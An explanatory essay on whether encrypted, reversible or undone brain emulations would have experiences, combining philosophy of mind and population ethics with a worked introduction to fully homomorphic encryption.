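# Encrypted, reversible and undone computations: would a mind run this way have experiences?

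## What are the three puzzle cases, and why are they hard?

Philosophers of mind use the word "experience" for what it is like to be in a state, such as how a toothache feels or how coffee smells. Whether a computer could have experiences is an open question, and a common answer is that it could if it ran the right program. But a computer can run the same program in different ways. It can work on encrypted data that nobody nearby can read. It can run on a machine that never erases anything, so that every step could be undone. It can also run the program and then actually undo every step, which returns the machine to its exact starting state. If the program simulates somebody's brain, do all these runs contain experiences, and are they the same ones?

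The question belongs to the philosophy of mind. It also matters to population ethics, which deals with how many beings there are and how well their lives go, because the answer changes how many minds we should count.

### The basic terms

A brain emulation is a program that simulates a particular brain's processing in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Wegloop and Vach's *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* gives electrophysiology and the distribution of neurotransmitters as examples of what such a program would simulate. It distinguishes emulations from neural networks that only mimic how a person behaves.

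Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays: what causes it, what it causes, and how it affects other states. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, compare this with a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the material. A functionalist can reject this narrower view. They might think, for instance, that part of pain's role is to act on hormones in a living body, and that processing data does not do this.

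A physical system implements a computation when it really carries that computation out. A laptop can implement a procedure for sorting a list of names, and so can a person with a box of index cards. It is much harder to say in general what makes a system implement a particular computation, because people can describe one physical process in many ways, and a description may depend more on the observer than on the machine. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of computational functionalism in which any computation that matters for consciousness must be an intrinsic property of the physical system. Encryption challenges this requirement because an outsider needs a key to see which computation the system is carrying out.

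The last term is supervenience. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates the idea with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to every molecule of pigment. The copy must match the original in every respect that the pigment determines, such as the colour at a given spot, but it differs in who painted it, because that depends on the history of the canvas. Supervenience does allow physical differences without a difference in what supervenes on them, as when the laptop and the index cards carry out the same sorting procedure.

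Chandaria and colleagues start from three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for a system: its inputs and outputs, the procedure that turns one into the other, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Computational functionalists believe that experience depends on the procedure. On their view, two machines that follow the same procedure do not differ in experience, even if they are built from different parts, but two machines that produce the same outputs by different procedures might.

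### The assumption behind the puzzles

All three puzzles start from the assumption that an ordinary computer running the right program would have experiences. Without it, the puzzles are uninteresting, because encrypting or reversing a computation can't remove experiences it never had.

Several well-known positions contradict the assumption. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), defend integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a physical system's power to shape its own possible past and future states. They expect that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star is not heavy. John Searle and Anil Seth look to the biology of living brains to explain consciousness, and Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that simulating consciousness is impossible.

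On the other side, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2025) argues partly from gradual replacement in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*. Suppose engineers replace a brain bit by bit with a simulation that behaves the same way. If the final product has no experience, experience must have faded or suddenly stopped along the way, while the person went on talking and acting as before. Taylor, following the philosopher David Chalmers, finds both outcomes hard to believe.

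Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The median was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine-learning systems. These figures are probably skewed upwards, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are likely overrepresented. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, though only about 36% accepted it or leaned towards it.

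### One hour, run in three ways

Ruth is a hypothetical emulated woman. A file holds the state of her brain at three o'clock. The computer uses this file and simulated sights and sounds to calculate her brain activity step by step until four. During the hour Ruth has a toothache, reads a letter from her brother and drafts a reply. On the assumption just described, in an ordinary run of this hour she feels the ache and whatever emotions the letter causes.

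For an encrypted run, the operator encrypts the file and the letter before starting. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. The machine therefore works on ciphertexts (encrypted data) for the whole hour and never decrypts them into plaintext. At four o'clock it holds another encrypted file. Anyone with the secret key, the number needed to decrypt the file, can recover a Ruth who remembers the toothache, along with her draft. To everyone else, the machine's contents look like random digits throughout.

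Jason Resch, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), described a similar arrangement, in which he gives his encrypted brain state to somebody else, who computes a year of it and returns the encrypted result. He saw a problem whether or not there is experience during the run. If there is, the emulated person has access to his own thoughts without the key that anyone else would need to read them. If there isn't, an emulation that will later describe its year in detail is, at least until somebody decrypts it, a philosophical zombie, which functions like a person but feels nothing.

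A computation is logically reversible when each state determines the one before it, so that the computation can run backwards. Ordinary computers are not reversible because they constantly overwrite their memory, and the new contents do not determine the old ones. A reversible machine keeps the information needed to recover its earlier states. It can produce the same results as an ordinary computer, and anyone can read them because nothing is encrypted, but every step it has taken can be undone. A living brain irreversibly gives off heat and leaves traces. The puzzle is whether this irreversibility is a side effect of having experiences or one of the things required for them.

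An undone run begins in the same way. But at four o'clock, before anyone has read or copied Ruth's draft, the machine applies its steps in reverse order. The draft disappears, then the memory of the letter, until the machine is back in the state it was in at three o'clock. Computer scientists call this uncomputing. The run from three to four is the forward pass, and the run that undoes it is the inverse pass. Deleting a file is less thorough, because traces of it survive in logs, in the warmed air around the computer or in the operator's memory. A record is any physical trace, anywhere, from which someone could in principle recover what happened. By stipulation, the undone run leaves no record.

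This last case is awkward because its description depends on which of Marr's levels we use. The undone run does nothing in terms of input and output, since the machine ends as it began, but its procedure is an hour of brain processing followed by the same processing backwards. A computational functionalist cares about procedure, so they cannot dismiss the first hour merely because the run leaves no result, and they must also account for the backward part.

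### Where the puzzles came from

Andrew Drucker, a former student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, came up with the encrypted brain. Aaronson discusses it in his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* In Drucker's version, somebody encrypts a simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the decryption key in another galaxy. The computation looks like a reshuffling of gibberish to everyone in this galaxy. Would it produce your consciousness?

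Eight years later, in a comment under his post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson wrote that Drucker had come up with the case only a couple of years after Craig Gentry discovered FHE. He also stated the case more precisely, saying that no one in this galaxy could tell the program's successive states from random bits in polynomial time, that is, with an amount of computing that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The post itself describes a related case from Daniel Gottesman, in which a woman named Alice uploads her brain and has it encrypted so that she can read emails she can't decrypt. Some later discussions, including Taylor's, credit the original puzzle to Aaronson.

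Aaronson raised the question about undoing in the same 2014 talk, for a quantum computer that simulates a brain by applying an operation U. The computer then applies the inverse operation, U⁻¹, to clear away leftover working data that would otherwise stop different branches of the computation from interfering with one another. Aaronson asked whether the simulated brain has its thoughts and feelings a second time while U⁻¹ runs, and if so, whether the second experience is the same as the first or differs because it is reversed in time. Or perhaps there are no experiences at all, since U followed by U⁻¹ is only a roundabout way of leaving everything as it was. Ruth's undone hour raises the same question for a machine that need not be quantum, and the reversible run raises only the part about the forward computation.

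Aaronson discussed both puzzles alongside some older ones. In one, each person on Earth simulates one of your neurons by passing slips of paper. In another, a gigantic table lists your response to every possible series of stimuli, but nobody ever consults it. He asked what exactly a computation must do to count as conscious, and he explored one tentative answer, that a conscious system must keep producing irreversible records. He added a note above the published text saying that the talk was for entertainment only.

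### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

One possible verdict on a run is that nobody feels Ruth's toothache. The machine goes through the processing, and if somebody later decrypts the file and wakes Ruth, she remembers an ache that nobody felt.

A second verdict is that the run contains an ache, but less of it than an ordinary run would. "Less" could mean that the pain is fainter, that it lasts for a shorter time, or that the run counts as only a fraction of a person in a count of people in pain. Anyone who defends this verdict has to specify which of these they mean.

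The ache may also be fully present, as bad as it would be in an ordinary run, even though nobody outside can detect it. Philosophers have long distinguished whether an experience exists from whether outsiders can find out about it. Chandaria and colleagues cite Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans, imaginary people who feel pain as strongly as everyone else but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or admit it.

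If a computation looks like random digits, concluding that it involves no experience requires a further premise, for example that an experience must be something an outsider could feasibly discover. That premise may be true, but it needs its own argument. The opposite conclusion needs one too, because the lack of any outward sign is no evidence that somebody is suffering in secret.

The three cases also differ in how far they hide evidence of any experience. During an encrypted run, the evidence exists and someone with the key could read it. After an undone run, no evidence remains. In a reversible run, an outsider can inspect Ruth's state as easily as on an ordinary computer, so the only dispute is whether she has the full experience, less of it or none.

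### Why the answer matters

If an operator runs Ruth's hour on ciphertexts a thousand times, this could add a thousand hours of toothache to the world, none, or some amount in between. A single undone run might contain one hour of pain, two if the inverse pass also hurts, or none. These differences matter to anyone who cares about the total amount of suffering.

Counting minds is already difficult when a computation is run in the ordinary way. Aaronson asks whether a computer that simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote, to guard against errors, creates three copies of your consciousness. Caviola and Saad considered giving their participants a rule for telling one digital mind from another but could not find a suitable one, though they judged that most of the answers would not depend heavily on it. If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040,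 the participants' median estimates suggest that within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

Chandaria and colleagues point out that granting moral standing to systems that feel nothing may take resources away from humans and animals that can suffer. If people instead deny moral standing to systems that do feel, they may create suffering on an enormous scale without noticing.

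Taylor imagines a corporation that uses brain emulations as workers and deliberately encrypts them while they work, decrypting the results afterwards, so that the work gets done without anyone experiencing it. This would be humane if encrypted emulations have no experiences. But if they have the same experiences as unencrypted ones, the workers are as bored or miserable as before, and the encryption has only made this harder to see.

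## How can a computer run a program on data it cannot read?

With most kinds of encryption, nobody could run Ruth's hour in encrypted form. An ordinary cipher turns her file into digits that nobody can usefully change without the key, so the operator would have to decrypt the file, run the emulation and encrypt the result. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the operator work without decrypting the file, because arithmetic on the ciphertexts gives an encrypted version of the result that the corresponding arithmetic on the plaintexts would give.

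In 1978, Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos noticed this property in RSA, then a new cipher. According to an explainer in ACM Queue, they saw that multiplying two numbers encrypted with RSA gives an encryption of their product. They suggested that some cipher might allow any computation on encrypted data, and Craig Gentry proposed the first plausibly secure one in 2009.

### The four procedures

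Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes a scheme as four procedures:

- Key generation produces a secret key and some data that its owner can publish.
- Encryption turns a plaintext into a ciphertext.
- Evaluation takes a program and some ciphertexts and produces a new ciphertext, without using the secret key.
- Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into plaintext.

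If x is the plaintext and f is the program, the procedures must satisfy

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

In Ruth's case, x is her state at three o'clock together with the letter, f is an hour of brain simulation, and f(x) is her state at four o'clock together with her draft. The equation requires that encrypting, running the program and then decrypting give the same result as running the program on the plaintext.

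A scheme can satisfy this equation without computing on encrypted data. The evaluation step could attach a description of f to the unchanged ciphertexts, and the decryption step could decrypt them and then run f. Ruth's hour would then take place in plaintext on the key-holder's machine. Gentry rules this out by requiring that an evaluated ciphertext be no longer than a fresh one and no harder to decrypt, however complicated f is. The work of simulating Ruth therefore has to happen during evaluation, on the ciphertexts.

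To run on encrypted data, a program has to be expressed as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates. XOR and AND gates are enough to build any circuit, given a supply of constant 1s. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two input bits differ, which is the same as adding them and keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. An AND gate outputs 1 if both input bits are 1, which is the same as multiplying them. So a cipher that lets anyone add and multiply encrypted bits as many times as they like lets them run any program on encrypted data.

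Gentry points out that evaluating a circuit on encrypted data means processing every input, because skipping some of the data would reveal that it didn't affect the result. An ordinary simulation of Ruth could save time by ignoring silent neurons, but an encrypted one has to process every neuron at every step. The operator also has to decide in advance how long Ruth's draft can be, and the circuit pads it or cuts it off to fit.

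### A worked example

Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, describe a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, you choose a small random number r and a large random number q, and calculate

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt c, you divide it by p and look at the remainder. If m + 2r is smaller than p, the remainder is m + 2r, which is odd when m is 1 and even when m is 0. Cryptographers call m + 2r the noise.

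Suppose the key is 101. With r = 2 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. With r = 3 and q = 5, it becomes 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. The key-holder divides these by 101 and gets remainders of 5 and 7. Both are odd, so both ciphertexts decrypt to 1. Somebody without the key can still add and multiply them:

| Operation | Resulting ciphertext | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit | Correct bit |
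|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 512 | 1,224 | 12 | 0 | 0 (1 XOR 1) |
| 712 × 512 | 364,544 | 35 | 1 | 1 (1 AND 1) |
| 712 × 512 × 712 | 259,555,328 | 74 | 0 | 1 (1 AND 1 AND 1) |

The addition works because the sum of two multiples of 101 is also a multiple of 101, which leaves a remainder of 5 + 7 = 12. In the first multiplication, every term that contains 101 also drops out, leaving 5 × 7 = 35. The second multiplication raises the noise to 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than the key, so dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 175 − 101 = 74. Because 101 is odd, subtracting it changes the odd 175 to the even 74, and the decrypted bit is wrong.

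Van Dijk and colleagues use remainders between −p/2 and p/2, so in their version the noise has to stay below half the key. Here 175 leaves a remainder of −27, which is odd and so gives the right answer by luck, but multiplying by 712 once more gives a wrong answer.

Real keys are far larger than 101. Gentry suggests a key of λ² binary digits and a q of λ⁵, where λ is a security parameter that sets how hard the scheme is to break. If λ is 100, the key is 10,000 binary digits long and a single encrypted bit takes up more than a gigabyte. Later schemes are much more compact and can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

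### How bootstrapping removes the noise

A larger key allows more multiplications before the noise causes errors, but an hour of brain simulation would need an enormous number of them in sequence. The key-holder could reduce the noise by periodically decrypting the data and encrypting it again. But then they would have to take part throughout the run, and Ruth's plaintext would repeatedly exist on their machine.

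Gentry found a way for the machine to refresh the ciphertexts without help. Stanford Engineering dates the idea to the summer of 2008, when he was an intern at IBM. Decryption is itself a program, which takes a secret key and a ciphertext and outputs a plaintext. Evaluation can run programs on encrypted inputs, so it can run this one too:

1. The owner encrypts the secret key and publishes the encrypted copy as part of the evaluation key, the data that others need in order to compute on ciphertexts.
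2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the machine encrypts its digits again, so that the plaintext is now under two layers of encryption.
3. The machine evaluates the decryption circuit on the encrypted key and the doubly encrypted digits. This removes the inner layer and leaves the outer one in place.

The result is a new encryption of the same bit. Decryption removes the old noise, so the only noise left is what the machine added while evaluating the decryption circuit. If this noise is small enough to allow at least one more gate, the machine can compute a little, refresh the ciphertexts and continue for as long as it needs to. Gentry called this bootstrapping.

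He compares it to a jeweller's workshop where the staff assemble rings inside locked boxes with gloves built into the sides. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the first box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key. The worker then uses the second box's gloves to open the first box and continue working.

The whole-number scheme can't do this as it stands, because decryption involves dividing by a very long number, which creates too much noise. Gentry's remedy is to publish a list of numbers, a few of which add up to approximately 1/p, give or take an even number. Only the key-holder knows which ones. Decryption then consists mostly of adding a few numbers, which the scheme can evaluate.

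A machine simulating Ruth would therefore run the decryption procedure again and again without ever holding any of her data in readable form. Even small networks need many of these bootstrapping operations. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) reports that ResNet-20, an image classifier, needs 37 for each picture, and the larger ResNet-18 needs 128.

### The program is usually visible

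The standard requirement for encryption is semantic security. Suppose an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme is semantically secure if the attacker has no feasible way to identify the encrypted message noticeably more often than by guessing. This requires encryption to be random, so that the same message has many ciphertexts, as 712 and 512 both encrypt 1. Even with a plaintext copy of Ruth's state at three o'clock, the operator couldn't check whether an encrypted file contained the same state.

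This protects the data but not the program, because evaluation takes the circuit as an unencrypted input. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, run a language model this way. They treat its architecture, its weights (the numbers set in training), the length of the prompt and the running time as public. Only the prompt and whatever the machine calculates from it are secret.

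An observer of Ruth's encrypted run could likewise read the program and see that it simulates neurons. If the operator stores her neural connections in the program, like the weights in Fan and colleagues' system, the observer also knows which brain is running, but not what it is thinking. If the connections are in the encrypted file, the observer knows only that the machine is simulating a brain of roughly the same size as hers.

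Philosophical discussions of encrypted minds tend to overlook that anyone can read the program, even though the data is encrypted. Aaronson wrote that nobody in our galaxy could feasibly tell the program's successive states from random bits. That is true, but it does not make the whole computation unrecognisable, since the program is readable.

The operator can also hide the program by using a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that takes a description of any program (up to some size) as data and runs it, much as a general-purpose computer does. The operator encrypts this description along with everything else. Gentry mentions that someone who has a cloud company search their encrypted files can encrypt the description of the search as well, so that the company cannot see what they are looking for. The onlooker sees the same circuit whether it is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll,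 and learns only limits on the program's size and running time. If someone argues that Ruth has no experience because nobody nearby could tell what the machine is computing, their argument applies only to this version of the case.

Van Dijk and colleagues define the cryptographic term "circuit privacy" to mean that even a person with the secret key can't learn which circuit produced a result, beyond what the result itself reveals. It doesn't hide the program from the operator who runs it.

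Encryption also does not stop people from interfering with the data. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a new letter, and the operator can feed it into Ruth's simulation or run a different program on her state. Fan and colleagues assume a server that follows the agreed procedure, so their guarantees do not cover such tampering. The operator could change what happens to Ruth without being able to find out how the change affected her.

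### Deleting the secret key does not remove it

The owner calculates the published keys from the secret key, and normally only one secret key fits them. In van Dijk and colleagues' scheme, the public key is a list of encryptions of zero. To encrypt a bit, you add together the bit, a random selection from this list and a little extra noise.

Removing the message bit from 712 and 512 gives 711 and 511, which both encrypt 0. Suppose the owner publishes these two numbers, and everyone knows that the key is an odd number between 64 and 127 and that the remainders are even and no larger than 6. Anyone can then find the key by trying each possibility. For example, 79 divides 711 exactly, but dividing 511 by 79 leaves 37, which is too large. Only 101 leaves an allowed remainder for both numbers, so it must be the key.

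With a key thousands of digits long, no known method could finish this search in a reasonable time, but it normally still has only one answer. Van Dijk and colleagues describe the secret key as the hidden approximate greatest common divisor of the numbers in the public key, meaning that each number is close to a multiple of it.

The same is true of CKKS, a popular scheme for calculating with decimal numbers. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (Kholod, Polyakov and Schlottke-Lakemper, 2024) gives its public key as the pair (−a·s + e, a), where s is the secret, a is random and e is a small error. Anyone could find s by ordinary algebra if e were left out. Adding e makes finding s extremely hard, but at normal settings only one sufficiently small s fits the public key with a small enough error.

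So if somebody destroys the only copy of the secret key in Drucker's distant galaxy, the published keys still determine it, though computing it from them is hard. Together with the ciphertexts, the published keys also determine Ruth's plaintext. Somebody with unlimited computing power could recover both the secret key and the plaintext.

An owner could avoid this by publishing nothing. A single ciphertext may then fit several keys and plaintexts. For example, 712 decrypts to 1 if the key is 101, but to 0 if it is 89. Wegloop and Vach's argument relies on this kind of ambiguity. But in practice an hour of encrypted brain simulation would need bootstrapping, so the machine would need an encrypted copy of the secret key, and that copy would normally determine the key too.

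### The security is unproven

Nobody has proved that FHE is secure, but cryptographers show that anyone who could break a scheme efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. For the whole-number scheme, that problem is finding an approximate common divisor.

Most current schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. One lattice problem is to find a very short line between two points of the grid. certFHE Community KB's *Efficient FHE from (Standard) LWE* describes a scheme by Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan whose security depends on the difficulty of the hardest cases of this problem. A large quantum computer could factor big numbers and break RSA, but researchers know of no efficient quantum method for these lattice problems. Kholod and colleagues call breaking such schemes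 infeasible even for quantum computers. Most researchers believe this, but no one has proved it, and a proof would also have to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

The simplest form of bootstrapping encrypts the secret key under its own public key, which requires the further assumption that doing so is safe. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits this, but he says its safety is typically difficult to prove. The owner can avoid the assumption by using a chain of different keys, each encrypted under the next, but then the length of the chain limits how long the computation can be.

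Even if all these assumptions hold, Ruth's data looks random only to people with limited computing power.

### How slow it is today

The first implementations took about 30 minutes to compute a single logic gate. In December 2023, the Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* gave a rule of thumb that FHE was several thousand times slower than computing on plaintext. Some recent measurements on neural networks show a much larger slowdown.

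In *mmFHE* (2026), a network that recognises gestures from radar signals takes 0.04 milliseconds on plaintext and 14.09 seconds under FHE. That is about 350,000 times slower, though differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. *EncFormer* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 30,000 times for language models such as BERT-base, which takes 4.5 milliseconds on plaintext. Its system combines FHE with a technique in which the parties exchange messages during the computation, so the figure does not measure FHE alone. In *FHEON* (2025), ResNet-20 needs 403 seconds and about 20 gigabytes of memory to classify one encrypted image.

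Larger models can now run on encrypted data too. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) generate text with Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, in under 100 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Fan and colleagues take 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with the same model on one high-end graphics processor. Bootstrapping took about a fifth of the time in the layer they timed in detail.

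Fan and colleagues also have to replace some of the model's functions with approximations, because CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around. In a plaintext test, these approximations made the model's predictions slightly worse. Their preprint leaves the encrypted run's score on this test blank, but reports that three encrypted trials on one prompt all produced the expected next token. A brain emulation run this way would also produce slightly different numbers from the plaintext version. Other FHE schemes calculate exactly on bits or whole numbers.

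Kholod and colleagues simulated a physical process, which makes their work closer to a brain emulation. Working on encrypted data, they solved an equation for how a steady flow carries a substance. The method worked, but they found it too slow for many practical uses and had to allow for errors that the encryption introduced.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, even in plaintext. If a plaintext emulation of Ruth ran at the speed of a living brain, an encrypted version that was 30,000 times slower would take almost three and a half years to run her hour, and one that was 350,000 times slower would take about forty years. In both cases, her simulated clock would still go from three to four.

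## Does an encrypted run carry out the same computation, or several at once?

While the machine works on Ruth's encrypted file, it does arithmetic on ciphertexts and never adds or multiplies the numbers that describe her neurons. A computational functionalist thinks that Ruth has her toothache if the machine implements her brain emulation. Whether this arithmetic counts as implementing it depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a program.

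### Why a rock does not run every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that implementation is trivial if a system implements a program whenever you can label its physical states so that the labels follow the program's steps. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock's atoms keep moving, so its exact physical state is different at each of four successive moments. If A means "the rock's state at moment one or three" and B means "its state at moment two or four", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any program with a finite number of states. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

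If this is all that implementation requires, computational functionalism has absurd consequences. The philosopher Paul Schweizer points out that buckets of water, microwave ovens and possibly stones would share our mental attributes. Encrypting Ruth's file would also make no difference, because an ordinary rock would have her toothache whether or not anyone ran the file.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires much more. He builds on his 1994 account, in which the causal structure of the physical system has to mirror the formal structure of the computation. The labels must be right for the steps that would have followed from other states and inputs, as well as for those that occurred. Putnam's labels cover only a single run, not what the rock would have done otherwise. The state of a complex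 program also has many components, such as the activity of each neuron. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the requirement about other inputs with multiplication. A system implements multiplication only if it would have given the right answers for other inputs as well as the ones it received. It isn't enough that we can interpret it as giving 9 for 3 × 3 on one occasion.

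The same paper discusses a difficulty with this. Whether a system computes depends on what it would have done given different input, but whether somebody is in pain presumably depends only on what actually happens. Tim Maudlin illustrated this in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia, which follows a fixed script for one run and has standby machinery that would take over if the input were different. Removing the standby machinery changes what Olympia would have done, but not what it does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* answers that only parts active in producing the system's present state count towards its computation.

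An encrypted run has no such standby machinery, because the operator has to evaluate the whole circuit every time. The same multiplications would have produced the other results if the inputs had been different.

### Testing one encrypted gate

The whole-number scheme with the key 101 is small enough to check against Chalmers's conditions. As before, an odd remainder after dividing by 101 means 1, an even remainder means 0, and multiplication computes AND. Suppose the machine actually multiplies 712 by 512, both of which encrypt 1. The table also shows what would have happened for the other three combinations of bits, using 711 and 511 as encryptions of 0.

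| First input | Second input | Product | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 (1) | 512 (1) | 364,544 | 35 | 1 |
| 712 (1) | 511 (0) | 363,832 | 30 | 0 |
| 711 (0) | 512 (1) | 364,032 | 28 | 0 |
| 711 (0) | 511 (0) | 363,321 | 24 | 0 |

All four results are correct for AND. The gate also works for any other pair of ciphertexts whose remainders are 10 or less, because the product of the remainders then stays below 101. In a long run, bootstrapping keeps the noise low enough for the gates to work. So the labels hold for inputs that never occurred, and nobody had to invent them after seeing the run.

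The wrong key fails this test. With the key 89, the ciphertext 512 also decrypts to 1. If the machine adds 512 to itself, the result, 1,024, should decrypt to 0, because 1 XOR 1 is 0. Dividing 1,024 by the correct key, 101, leaves a remainder of 14, which decrypts to 0. But dividing it by 89 leaves 45, which decrypts to 1. The key 89 assigns a bit to every ciphertext, but those bits do not change as the program requires.

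The requirement about separate parts is easy to meet if each bit of Ruth's state has its own ciphertext in its own stretch of memory. It is harder to meet in schemes that pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, because each number affects digits throughout the ciphertext and no stretch of memory belongs to a particular neuron. Chalmers's condition might still hold if "separate parts" can mean quantities that vary independently, even when they share a location. If the parts must be in separate places, a packed run fails the condition and an unpacked run meets it, although both decrypt to the same state of Ruth.

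### Is the mapping too complicated?

The mapping from ciphertexts to bits is decryption, and nobody could feasibly find it without the key. A philosopher who wants to rule out rocks could limit how complicated a mapping may be, but whether that limit also rules out Ruth depends on what "complicated" means.

It could mean that the mapping takes a long time to write down. Decryption needs only a short procedure and a key, whereas Putnam's mapping needs new entries for every moment of the run. Mapping an hour of Ruth's run would therefore require a very long list.

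A mapping could also be too complicated because applying it requires doing the whole computation yourself. To label the rock's states as Ruth's, you first have to simulate her brain to find out what it would do at each moment, and the rock contributes nothing to that simulation. Decryption doesn't require you to simulate anything, because the machine has already done that, so the procedure is the same whether the plaintext describes a brain or a payroll.

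An encrypted run is ruled out only if the limit is on how hard the mapping is to discover. But that difficulty depends on the searcher's computing power, and it isn't obvious why this should affect whether Ruth is in pain.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use FHE to show that a system's computation can be very different from the patterns visible in its data. They start with a less extreme case, a small neural network that learned to classify an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. It classified both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%. A researcher who looked for the strongest patterns could miss one of the network's two tasks.

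A researcher inspecting an encrypted computation might find no meaningful pattern, even though the data at each step decrypts to the data at the same step of the original computation. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute systematically without holding the relevant features in any easily readable form. They assume that the encrypted system carries out the original computation, so their example doesn't settle what a system must do to implement a computation. Still, it shows that failing to find Ruth's toothache in the machine's memory is poor evidence that the machine isn't simulating one.

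They treat a pattern of activity as a representation if people can reliably decode it and if changing it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The encrypted toothache meets both conditions. The key-holder can decode it, and if someone replaced the relevant ciphertexts with encryptions of a painless state, the decrypted Ruth would no longer remember an ache. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the philosopher Shagrir holds that a system computes only if it has states that represent something, so he would need to decide whether a ciphertext represents a neuron's activity when nobody nearby can read it.

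### Does the machine need the right architecture?

Some theories of consciousness require a particular arrangement of parts. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, describe a Conscious Turing Machine based on global workspace theory, which compares consciousness to a stage in front of a large audience. The audience is ten million or more specialised processors that compete to put a small piece of information on the stage. The machine broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness as the simultaneous reception of this broadcast, which they call conscious attention in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024).

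An ordinary Turing machine could simulate all of this one step at a time. Blum and Blum argue that the simulation would not have the feeling of consciousness, because it would record that a simultaneous broadcast took place without making one. If they are right, a simulation on an ordinary processor has no such feeling, whether or not it is encrypted, so this is an objection to the assumption behind the puzzles rather than to encryption.

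To isolate the effect of encryption, suppose engineers build the audience out of ten million separate chips that all work on ciphertexts. An encrypted broadcast can still reach every chip at once, but the competition works differently. A plaintext machine compares two bids and passes on the winner. An encrypted machine can't read the result of the comparison, so it has to calculate something like s·a + (1 − s)·b, where a and b are the bids and s is an encrypted 1 or 0, so that the losing bid is multiplied by zero.

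Blum and Blum also think that limited resources, including time, contribute to the feeling of consciousness, and encryption makes a machine thousands of times slower. This gives them some reason to treat an encrypted machine differently even if it has the right architecture. But they would have to explain why slowness matters when everything inside the machine, including its simulated clock, slows down together.

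Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, come close to the opposite view. They compare very different circuits that perform the same computation, one of them without any feedback. They argue that a mathematical measure of consciousness must give the same result for isomorphic computations, whose states match one to one and follow corresponding steps. An encrypted computation isn't quite isomorphic to the unencrypted one, because many ciphertexts match each plaintext. The two correspond only if we group all the ciphertexts of the same bit together.

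### Do the groups belong to the machine?

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, ask whether such groups belong to the system or only to an observer's description of it. They accept that labels are arbitrary, since an observer can interpret the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. But whether a given voltage opens a transistor does not depend on anyone's interpretation. They require any computation relevant to consciousness to stay the same when somebody renames the system's variables, and to be reflected in how the system would respond if somebody changed one of its parts.

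*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* distinguishes implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it, and holds that only realization matters for consciousness. If an observer can invent a code under which a system's states follow some program for all relevant inputs, the system implements that program. It realizes the program only if the coded states also make a difference to how the system responds to disturbances.

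The paper doesn't discuss encryption, but ciphertexts could be an example of such a code. In an ordinary computer, a 1 can switch a transistor on and a 0 can switch it off. In the encrypted machine, each bit has many possible ciphertexts with different digits, so no transistor switches on because Ruth's bit is 1. Changing a random digit of a ciphertext also usually adds so much noise that the next multiplication goes wrong and the machine no longer follows the program.

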